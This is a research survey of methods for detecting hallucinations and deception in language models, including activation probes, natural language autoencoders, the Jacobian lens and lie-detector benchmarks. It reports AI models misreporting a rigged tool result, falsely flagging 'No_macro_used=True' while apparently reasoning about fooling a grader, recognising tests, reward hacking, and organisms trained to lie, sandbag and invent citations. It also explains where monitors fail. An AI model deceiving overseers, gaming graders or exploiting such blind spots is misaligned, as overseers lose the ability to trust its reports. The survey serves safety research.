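Here h is the original vector and ĥ is the reconstruction. Leaving something important out of a description makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it, and nobody has to label what any activation means. The researchers measure the share of the variation between vectors that the reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

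That formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, they became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries written by Claude. This has so far kept the descriptions in ordinary language.

One of their examples comes from testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A user set an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked the model to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, so the user got the right number but a misleading account of where it came from. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token of the reported answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to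 deceive.

That timing would make live detection difficult, because a service that streams immediately would show users the number before the verbalizer could start.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and put a variable at the top that read "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who read the script could see that this was false. The descriptions added a possible motive, since they contained reasoning about how to mislead a grader that did not appear in the model's visible output. If the descriptions are right, such evidence could help distinguish a lie from a mistake.

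Descriptions of activations are often wrong in detail. For one short poem, they mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. They could check these claims against the text. They have no such record of a model's reasoning, so they look for support from other methods. In the arithmetic example, a separate analysis also found that the model had computed 491 in advance.

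Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports descriptions suggesting that the model took the situation for a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. To check whether the descriptions changed when they should, the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and the rate of such descriptions generally fell or stayed the same. They warn against treating these percentages as a measure of how suspicious the model actually was.

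The method is far too expensive to run on every token of a live answer. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 600-token legal answer would need

600 × 500 = 300,000 tokens

of description. That is about 13 times what SAFE's model calls produced for an answer of similar length. Even if a service could write all the descriptions at once, each would take more than 8 seconds at 60 tokens a second, and something would then have to read them. A service could apply the method to a few tokens that a cheaper detector had already flagged, but only if it was willing to hold back the answer in the meantime.

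### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other tool gives a short list of words instead of a description. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as the Jacobian lens. Suppose someone slightly changes an activation in one of the middle layers. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors from which the model predicts its tokens, both at that position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The researchers average this matrix over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

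J(layer ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The function norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn final vectors into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts. An older method called the logit lens leaves out J, and gives similar results in the last layers but becomes unreliable in earlier ones.

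In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing the calculation down. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still. None of these words was in the output. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens gave "secretly" and "trick".

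The lens could run during generation with very little extra computation. It uses one fixed vector per word at each layer, so checking for a word means multiplying the activation by that vector, as a linear probe does with its weights. In a model with 8 billion parameters, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer takes about 540 million multiplications per token, or about 7% of the work of the forward pass. Watching for 50 chosen words takes about 205,000, which is negligible. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of the computation required, likewise found that monitoring added almost no overhead during generation if the list of words was small.

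A reading that takes little compute can still be hard to interpret. A service that checked readings for "secretly" and "trick" would probably flag summaries of spy novels, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. The basic lens also has only single-token labels, and an idea such as "overturned on appeal" takes several tokens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens identifies variables but does not show how the model computes them. For example, a readout of "seven" does not show whether the model calculated the number or remembered it.

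Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and gives little or no weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original. It still uses one matrix per layer, so running it should take little extra compute.

### Missing signals and unused ones

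Even if neither tool finds anything suspicious, the model may still represent something they missed. For example, in one Jacobian lens experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage about past events and asked it either to continue the passage or to say when the events took place. Claude used the right tense in both cases, so it must have represented the tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when Claude was asked when the events took place.

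Natural language autoencoders have similar gaps. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, signs of test awareness appeared less often in the autoencoders' descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of a test showed no sign of it. Results also depend on the layer. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle revealed that the model knew about these flaws, but one for a later layer did not. A description with no sign of deception therefore does not prove that an answer is honest.

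Conversely, a detector may find information that the model does not use. In the arithmetic example, the tool's result of 492 was in the activations, and the separate analysis found a feature for numbers ending in 92. But the model's earlier answer had a stronger influence, and the model wrote 491. A probe for the tool's result could have found it and still given the wrong impression of what determined the output.

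To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. The known-entity features and some of the autoencoder's descriptions pass this test. Before Claude completed a rhyme, one description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They then turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. The rhyme changed as they intended about half the time.

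A detector that only flags outputs can rely on information that the model does not use, as long as that information correlates with lying on the service's real traffic. But the correlation may come from the topic or from an instruction in the prompt, and then it can disappear when the lies change. Changing what the model writes requires information that affects the output.

In the Jacobian lens paper, researchers split the activation vectors for various concepts into a part that the lens can express, which held about 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. The new choice appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the small part, and in 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. A probe trained on the remainder might therefore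 identify the concept well but be almost useless for changing the answer.

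## How does a detector flag invented facts as they are written?

To flag an invented citation as it appears, a probe needs training text labeled to show exactly which tokens are wrong. Obeso and colleagues produced such text for five open models and trained probes that score every token of a long answer.

### Entities instead of claims

Pipelines such as SAFE need whole sentences, and they usually reword the claims they check, so the claims don't match particular tokens in the answer. Obeso and colleagues therefore label entities: names, dates, places, quantities and citations. Each entity occupies a definite run of tokens. In one model's answers, the median entity was 5 tokens long, and nine in ten had 13 or fewer. At 60 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, a 13-token citation takes about 0.2 seconds to write. The approach assumes that a false claim usually contains an invented or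 misused entity, which is often but not always true.

The researchers needed answers that mixed real entities with invented ones. They took 2,280 fact-seeking prompts from an existing set, LongFact, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. These covered specialised topics, biographies, research questions that call for references, and landmark American court cases. They chose landmark cases because the models often declined to answer questions about less famous ones, which left nothing to label. They also added a request for "as many specific details and examples as possible" to every prompt, which probably makes models invent more than they do in ordinary conversation.

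### Labels from a model with web search

Claude Sonnet 4, equipped with web search, read each answer, extracted the entities and looked them up. It labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". A real name in the wrong place counted as an error. The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinations, so a genuine but obscure judgment that the search failed to find would enter the training data as an invention.

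To measure the noise in the labels, the researchers had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and plant 904 errors in 100 of them. The labelling pipeline caught 729 of the errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. The errors it missed were all ones it had not picked out as entities. On a separate sample of 50 entities from real answers, a human checker agreed with 84% of the labels. Relabelling 224 test answers with the larger Claude Opus 4 raised the probes' AUC by only about 0.01, although the two labelling models come from the same developer and may well make the same mistakes.

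The noise also affects the test scores, because the same pipeline labelled the test answers. Suppose a test contains 1,000 entities, 200 of them false, and the pipeline errs as often as it did on the Wikipedia passages. It then labels 161 false entities and 126 sound ones as hallucinations. Against those labels, a detector that separated true from false perfectly would have an AUC of only

161/287 + ½ × 126/287 ≈ 0.78

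With 400 false entities instead of 200, the figure would be 0.89. A probe can exceed these ceilings only by also predicting some of the pipeline's mistakes, for example by flagging facts too obscure to find online. The audit's error rates may not hold for real answers, but an AUC around 0.9 on such labels does not quite measure how well a probe detects falsehood.

### Why the training data must include falsehoods

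Labels like these are expensive, and true statements alone would be much cheaper to collect. But Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a detector cannot in general be trained on true statements alone, for example by giving it a complete set of law reports and having it flag whatever doesn't fit.

A court that numbers its judgments 1, 2, 3 and so on can illustrate their argument. The detector isn't told whether or where the numbering stops. It receives the numbers of real judgments one at a time, in any order and with repeats, and can check whether a chatbot would produce any given number. This chatbot would produce every number, so it hallucinates if the numbering ever stops, but not if the numbering goes on forever.

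Suppose the detector has seen only judgments numbered up to 100. If the numbering stops there, the detector must eventually conclude that the chatbot hallucinates. But judgments 101 to 200 may then appear, and if the numbering stops at 200, the detector must eventually reach the same conclusion again. The judgments in an endless series could keep appearing this way, and the detector would keep returning to the wrong answer without ever settling on the right one.

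A labelled falsehood can settle whether the chatbot invents facts. Once the detector is given "3529: no such judgment" and confirms that the chatbot would produce 3529, no later example can change the answer. Karbasi and colleagues show that labelled true and false statements make detection possible for every countable collection of "worlds", each a full set of true statements. Detection from true statements alone is possible only if the detector could also work out which world it is in, and few collections allow that.

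The theorem concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a working probe has to identify which token is wrong. It also sets no limit on how long the detector may take. The positive result assumes that the detector eventually sees every possible statement, correctly labelled. It therefore guarantees nothing about statements missing from the training data, which are the ones a live service has to judge. The result does give a reason to pay for labelled falsehoods, but no estimate of how many are enough.

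### Training on the token that is wrong

Obeso and colleagues attach the linear probe described earlier about 95% of the way through the model's layers. Marking every token of a false entity as hallucinated, the obvious way to train the probe, can mislabel correct tokens. If the model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2001, perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong, because "born in 20" fits both years. Training would then penalize the probe for correctly giving the earlier tokens low scores.

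The researchers' loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, therefore has two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ over tokens [weight × BCE(label, p)] + ω × Σ over spans [BCE(label, highest p in the span)]

A span is the run of tokens that makes up one entity. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p if the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) if it isn't, where p is the probe's score.

Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the year is wrong, the token term before weighting is

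2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32

and training would push up the scores of "born" and "in", which appear in every biography. The span term looks only at the highest score and comes to 0.11, so it leaves the probe nearly alone. If the year is right, the same span term is −ln(0.1) = 2.30, because a single high score in a sound entity is enough to raise a false alarm.

Training starts with ω at 0, so that the probe learns from every token, and gradually raises it to 1. In the token term, tokens inside entities carry ten times the weight of others, because the many ordinary words would otherwise dominate. The weighting also limits the effect of errors the labelling pipeline missed, since these count as ordinary words.

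### Scores on long answers

At test time, an entity's score is again the highest score among its tokens. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested. Recall is measured at the threshold where the detector flags 10% of the supported entities.

| Detector | Long answers: AUC | Long answers: recall | Medical answers: AUC | Trivia: AUC | Mathematics: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
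| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The linear probe clearly beat semantic entropy on long answers, even though semantic entropy needs ten sampled continuations for each entity. The probes did as well on medical answers, which came from a dataset excluded from training, as on the kinds of prompt used in training. Results were also similar across common types of entity, such as people, dates and organisations.

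Signals from token probabilities do badly partly because a model may be uncertain only at the start of an invented passage. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Snel and Oh that entropy detects the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUC near 0.8 but is close to chance on the rest. Once a model has written the first digits of an invented case number, for example, it may complete the number with little uncertainty.

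Asking the model directly works even worse. Obeso and colleagues showed each of their two main models sentences from its own answers and asked it whether each sentence contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task barely helped. Newer models may be better at this task.

A recall of about 70% means that the detector misses three invented entities in ten. It also flags one sound entity in ten, which adds up in an answer with dozens of them. The test can understate how many false alarms a user would see, because it scores only the entities that the labelling pipeline picked out. If the detector flags an ordinary word between two entities, the user sees a false alarm that isn't counted in the false positive rate.

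### Trivia and mathematics

The trivia scores are higher partly because the researchers removed doubtful cases. They had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong.

Trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but probes trained only on trivia were less accurate on long answers. Their AUC there was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia examples did not close the gap. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers had an AUC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on trivia. A trivia answer contains only one fact, so training on trivia doesn't involve finding one wrong date in a paragraph of correct ones.

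Mathematics is a harder test of transfer because a solution has no entities to invent. The researchers labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct and scored it by its highest-scoring token. The linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.86 without training on mathematics. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did about as well as the linear probe. The researchers take the results as a hint that the probes detect more than fabricated names.

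The maths result doesn't show that the probe found the faulty step. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read only the text of a model's reasoning. The researchers replaced the final answer with the correct one, or deleted the lines containing it, and left the reasoning unchanged. Several detectors then performed very differently, so they had been relying on the answer more than on the steps. The study included no activation probes, but the same test would show whether a probe responds to a bad step or only to a doubtful final answer.

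### Adapters change what the model writes

For the last row of the table, Obeso and colleagues trained the probe together with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to the weights of the layers below the probe. Unlike a plain probe, the adapters change the model's activations to make invented entities easier for the probe to detect. The model also uses those activations to produce its next token, so its answers change too.

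The effects on Llama-3.1-8B were considerable. In the table, "preferred" is how often GPT-4.1 chose the altered model's answers over the original's. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Version | Preferred | MMLU | AUC on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 50% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, default training | 34% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, strong penalty for drift | 53% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

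Most of the researchers' experiments used the default training, so the best detection scores came from models that probably wrote worse answers than the original. The researchers addressed this by penalising the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's token probabilities differ from the original's. With a strong penalty, the adapters kept nearly all of their detection advantage, and the answers were about as good as before.

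Some changes improved the model's answers. In one example, the original Llama-3.3-70B gave the wrong name for a referee without a caveat. With lightly restrained adapters and a probe at the last layer, it still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm the name. The researchers describe such cases as anecdotal and saw them only with probes at the last layer.

### What a second reader can detect

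When a probe was attached to a model that had not written the answer, its AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the model read its own text. This comparison tested whether a probe works better on the model that writes the answer, since that model's activations could show that it was guessing. Each of the five models read answers written by the others, using its own probe and adapters, which were trained on its own answers.

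The reader model has no access to the writer model's activations, so most of what these probes detect must be recoverable from the text. That weakens the idea that they rely on information found only inside the writer. They may be detecting how plausible a passage looks to a model trained on many facts, such as whether a name goes with a date or whether a journal volume is likely to exist. Larger readers did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the reader's factual knowledge matters and not just its sensitivity to style. However, larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of the difference. All the probes caught errors more easily in small models' answers. The researchers suspect that large models state correct facts that a smaller reader has never learned. If so, a small reader would be poorly suited to checking the strongest current models.

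These results come from probes with adapters, and training the adapters can make the model better at checking facts. A plain linear probe might depend more on signals specific to the model that wrote the text. The remaining gap of 0.02 to 0.04 might also reflect private knowledge, or only the fact that each probe was trained on its own model's answers.

The transfer helps a law firm whose chatbot supplier doesn't give access to the model's activations. The firm can run the chatbot's text through an open model and read that model's activations instead. This requires a second model to process every answer, but the chatbot's own model is unchanged, so the adapters can't degrade its writing.

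Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, built a detector on this principle. A small open model reads the finished text, and a classifier combines eighteen measurements of its activity, including how much of its attention goes to a source document. They trained the classifier on about 72,000 examples and compared seven readers. The AUC varied by only 2.3 percentage points between them, although the largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that are supposed to follow a given document, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion. This seems to conflict with the other study, where larger readers had an advantage. A likely explanation is that a reader given the source needs less knowledge of its own.

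A second model can also locate errors in reasoning. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to mark the wrong tokens in mathematical solutions. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that are flagged. On one standard set of problems, their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 64, compared with 55 for a 32-billion-parameter general reasoning model. But the smallest detector also flagged 5% to 11% of the tokens in correct solutions, depending on the test, while the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 1% to 4%.

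Itkin tests detection without using any model's activations, relying instead on 33 features computed from the answer, the source document and two outside models. In RAGTruth, 90% of the words that follow a hallucinated word are also hallucinated, compared with 0.6% of those that follow a sound one. A classifier that judged each word separately had an AUC of 0.73, and one that also considered the surrounding words reached 0.84. But the second classifier reads the text in both directions, so flagging a word as it is written would require words the model has not yet produced.

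### More elaborate probes

A linear probe reads one layer and can only add up weighted activations. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, read all layers at once. They treat the activations from successive layers as a sequence and train a small attention network to weight the layers. When both methods were trained on the models' default answers, this one beat a linear probe on the last layer by a modest 0.1 to 2.5 points of AUC. On Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of entropy did better than either. The method reads only the last token of a short answer, so in this form it scores the whole answer and can't flag a citation partway through.

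*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) keeps the token-by-token approach but replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, trained on the labelled answers from Obeso and colleagues using Qwen2.5-7B. On long answers, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate only rose from 0.69 to 0.70, so a service that can tolerate about that many false alarms would gain little from the change. On medical answers, the linear probe had the higher AUC.

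Some of their other figures should be read with caution. The accuracy column in their results repeats the AUC column to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a mistake. Entropy has an AUC of 0.31 on their trivia test, so it ranks cases in the wrong order more often than not. Obeso and colleagues, however, report 0.94 for entropy on trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies must have scored different things, so their figures are not comparable.

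### Newer models and written reasoning

The closest replication comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used the expanded set of prompts with Gemma-3-12B, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the answers by web search. Because the entities in a live answer are not marked, one probe finds where each entity begins and ends, and a second scores the entity from the activations across it.

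In validation, where Gemini had marked the entities, the second probe reached an AUC of 0.94. The researchers then ran both probes on answers as the model generated them, at a fixed threshold of 0.7. In the main setting, 85% of the flags were right, and the probes caught 56% of the hallucinated entities. These figures are compatible with the AUC because the threshold was strict, and they give a better idea of what a user would get. Some of the loss in performance may come from misplaced entity boundaries, and some from further training of the model after the researchers built the probes.

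In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a probe to score each sentence of a model's long reasoning as the model finishes it. The probe averages the activations of the sentence's tokens, giving later tokens more weight because the model has processed more of the sentence by then. Claude 4.5 supplied the labels. The probe's AUC was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the only one of the three built for long reasoning.

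Early errors were the hardest to catch. On Llama, at a fixed threshold, recall was between 0.31 and 0.34 in the first third of the reasoning and above 0.80 in the last third. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and a late flag may only confirm that the reasoning has already gone wrong. The probe ranked early sentences better than late ones, with an AUC of about 0.89 compared with 0.82, but it scored most early errors below the threshold. A lower threshold for early sentences might catch more of these errors but also cause more false alarms.

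Both studies used small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The transfer tests suggested that errors are harder to spot in the answers of larger models. If so, detectors may score lower on the systems most people use.

### Errors that leave no false entity

Many false statements contain only real entities. In one span from the data of Obeso and colleagues, a model attributes a failed Senate ratification to the supposed opposition of Senator Henry Jackson. The Senate and Jackson are both real, so any error lies in how the sentence connects them. The labelling pipeline sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes are trained on some false relations, but these are a minority of the training data. A chatbot would make this kind of error if it cited a real judgment for a point the court never decided, or if it wrongly summarised a supplied document. The method doesn't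 target summarisation errors either.

Detectors may also miss errors that a model has learned as facts, which Cheang and colleagues found hard for probes to catch. Obeso and colleagues don't report separate scores for learned errors and guesses, so a good average could hide poor results on learned errors. A second model reading the text may have learned the same errors.

The researchers consider the detector's reliability "insufficient for production deployment". They cite its recall of about 70% and an experiment in which the system abandoned an answer whenever the probe fired. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully in that experiment also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

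## Can a detector tell a lie from a mistake?

Detectors can usually separate lies from honest answers when the model was prompted to lie. They do much worse on lies a model learned to tell in training, and most tests leave out honest mistakes. Their performance is also hard to measure, because researchers must first establish that a model was lying.

### What counts as evidence of belief

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, as Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the sentence as a reflex.

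The Institute trained a model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery and being pleased with the trip, the model wrote "je suis allée" and "contente", the forms a woman would use for herself, rather than the masculine "allé" and "content". But when a user asked whether the model believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. The translation is evidence that the model believed the user was female, which contradicts its denial. The user's actual gender doesn't matter, because the denial is about what the model believes. In its chain of thought, the model also wrote that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, which supports this reading.

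Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation clearly states it, as when a prompt mentions the contamination behind a drug recall.
- The model says it once researchers remove the pressure to lie.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

A lie detector judges whether a model believes what it says, so even a perfect one could pass false statements and flag true ones. If a model has mistakenly learned that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, "Chicago" is an honest answer. If it says "Honolulu" to mislead the user, it is lying, even though the answer is correct. A lie detector therefore can't replace fact-checking.

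### Why the evidence is circular

Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already expose. They can use the French model because its translations and chain of thought reveal its belief. If a model concealed its belief in every setting, researchers would have no grounds for labelling its denials as lies and couldn't include them in a test. Test scores may therefore overstate how well detectors would do on the best-hidden lies.

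Misleading behaviour does not by itself show an intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares a stick insect, whose body fools predators without any plan, with a poker player who bluffs to make an opponent fold. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is harder to classify. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical would help show which explanation is right. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a response to the name, without representing what Alice will believe.

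Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a false statement is a lie. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt that cast it as a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the president. The model responded with a novelistic scene, describing the agent's stiff posture and calm face before assuring the president that the documents were safe. This counts as dishonest under the test's rules, but the model may only have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked the model who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

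A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim. But simply asking a model to stop role-playing nearly always ended scenarios like the secret agent's. They conclude that the prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake, even though the same model calls itself Gemini elsewhere.

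Labelling knowing falsehoods is easier than labelling deceptive intent, but it doesn't remove these problems, because researchers still need to know what the model believed at that moment. Chain-of-thought labels are clearer when a model writes down its plan to deceive. However, a test built only from such cases can't show whether a detector would catch deception the model doesn't write down.

### Probes trained on paired instructions

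Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential lie detector in 2025, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). To build it, Goldowsky-Dill's team prompts a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. After each prompt they insert the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and collect the activations at every token except the last five. This leaves out the part that makes the statement true or false. Because the remaining words are identical, a probe trained on this data can learn to distinguish the two cases only by the instruction's effect on the activations. The hope is that this effect resembles an intention to deceive in other situations.

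Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe had a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent error in the code that set the threshold. The probe averages its token scores over a whole reply, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded.

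Setting the threshold from pooled tokens gives long replies more weight. Suppose that of 100 ordinary replies, 98 have 200 low-scoring tokens each and two have five high-scoring tokens each. The two short replies make up 2% of the replies but only 0.05% of the tokens, so the threshold can fall below both of their averages. The detector would then flag both, which is twice the intended rate of false alarms. With the threshold set correctly, recall on the original study's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

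Thresholds for such probes are generally fragile. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change recall. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by models that use software tools, a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. If lies are rare in real traffic, a service may need an even lower false positive rate.

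### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies, including lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they learned to tell in training. Cooney and colleagues report that instruction-pair probes and a method based on token probabilities each had near-chance balanced accuracy in many Liars' Bench settings.

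Some of the failures may come from wrong labels. In one setting, models answered multiple-choice questions for a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and a wrong answer could count as a lie if the model normally got the question right. When Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with the labels on 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The original question set also seems to contain many errors, so an answer marked as a lie could be correct and the answer key wrong.

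Hopkins and colleagues had similar trouble with their own data, and about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. They used the revised labels to fine-tune models to say whether the models had lied. On types of lie included in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than without the fine-tuning. Adding more kinds of lies to the training data didn't help. But detectors sometimes transferred between similar settings. One trained on models' false claims that they couldn't do a task also worked when models deliberately played chess badly.

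Natarajan and colleagues addressed poor transfer by training probes to detect particular kinds of deception. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, some about bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained probes on the small open model Gemma-2-9B. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts. Across ten test sets, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative averaged 0.721, and choosing the best targeted probe for each test set gave an average of 0.797.

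The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same test used to evaluate it. With 23 targeted probes to choose from, some of the gain could be luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a targeted probe often helps when the type of deception is known in advance. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data on 31 models and found no overall gain, with median balanced accuracy going from 0.84 to 0.81. They did not match each probe to a type of lie, so their result is evidence that the varied data doesn't improve a general probe, but it doesn't show whether targeted probes help. The operator of a public chatbot can't know which kind of lie will come next, so they would have to run several targeted probes together, and each would add false alarms.

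### Four detectors on 31 models

For their main comparison, Cooney and colleagues used 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They gave each model trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked each question twice, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying. The lying prompts used direct orders, pressure or role-play, and half of them also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

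The four detectors included the instruction-pair probe and a new one, the Did-You-Lie probe. After the model replies, the researchers ask it "did you lie in the last message?" and the probe reads the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. The training examples include lies that the model later confesses and lies that it denies, so the probe can't rely on the answer alone. It has to learn some other difference between a truthful "no" and a false one.

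The unrelated-questions method, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only token probabilities. After the model replies, it asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the reply. It records how much more likely "yes" is than "no" for each question, and a classifier checks the 50 numbers for patterns that tend to follow a lie.

The remaining detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the chain of thought and the reply but not the system prompt. It rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a flag. The researchers calibrated the other three detectors to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

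All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The judge probably followed this trend partly because more capable models more often write out their reasoning, which it can read. It scored 0.98 on the large reasoning model GLM-5.1 but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't write out a chain of thought.

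### Lies learned in training

A model that has learned to deceive during training may behave differently from one that is prompted to deceive. Researchers test this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing open model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The hidden behaviours included assuming the user's gender, deliberately failing at mathematics in English, and inventing academic citations in answers about AI safety.

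To create each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and then trained the model to respond the same way without the prompt. They removed any example whose chain of thought gave no clear sign of the hidden belief.

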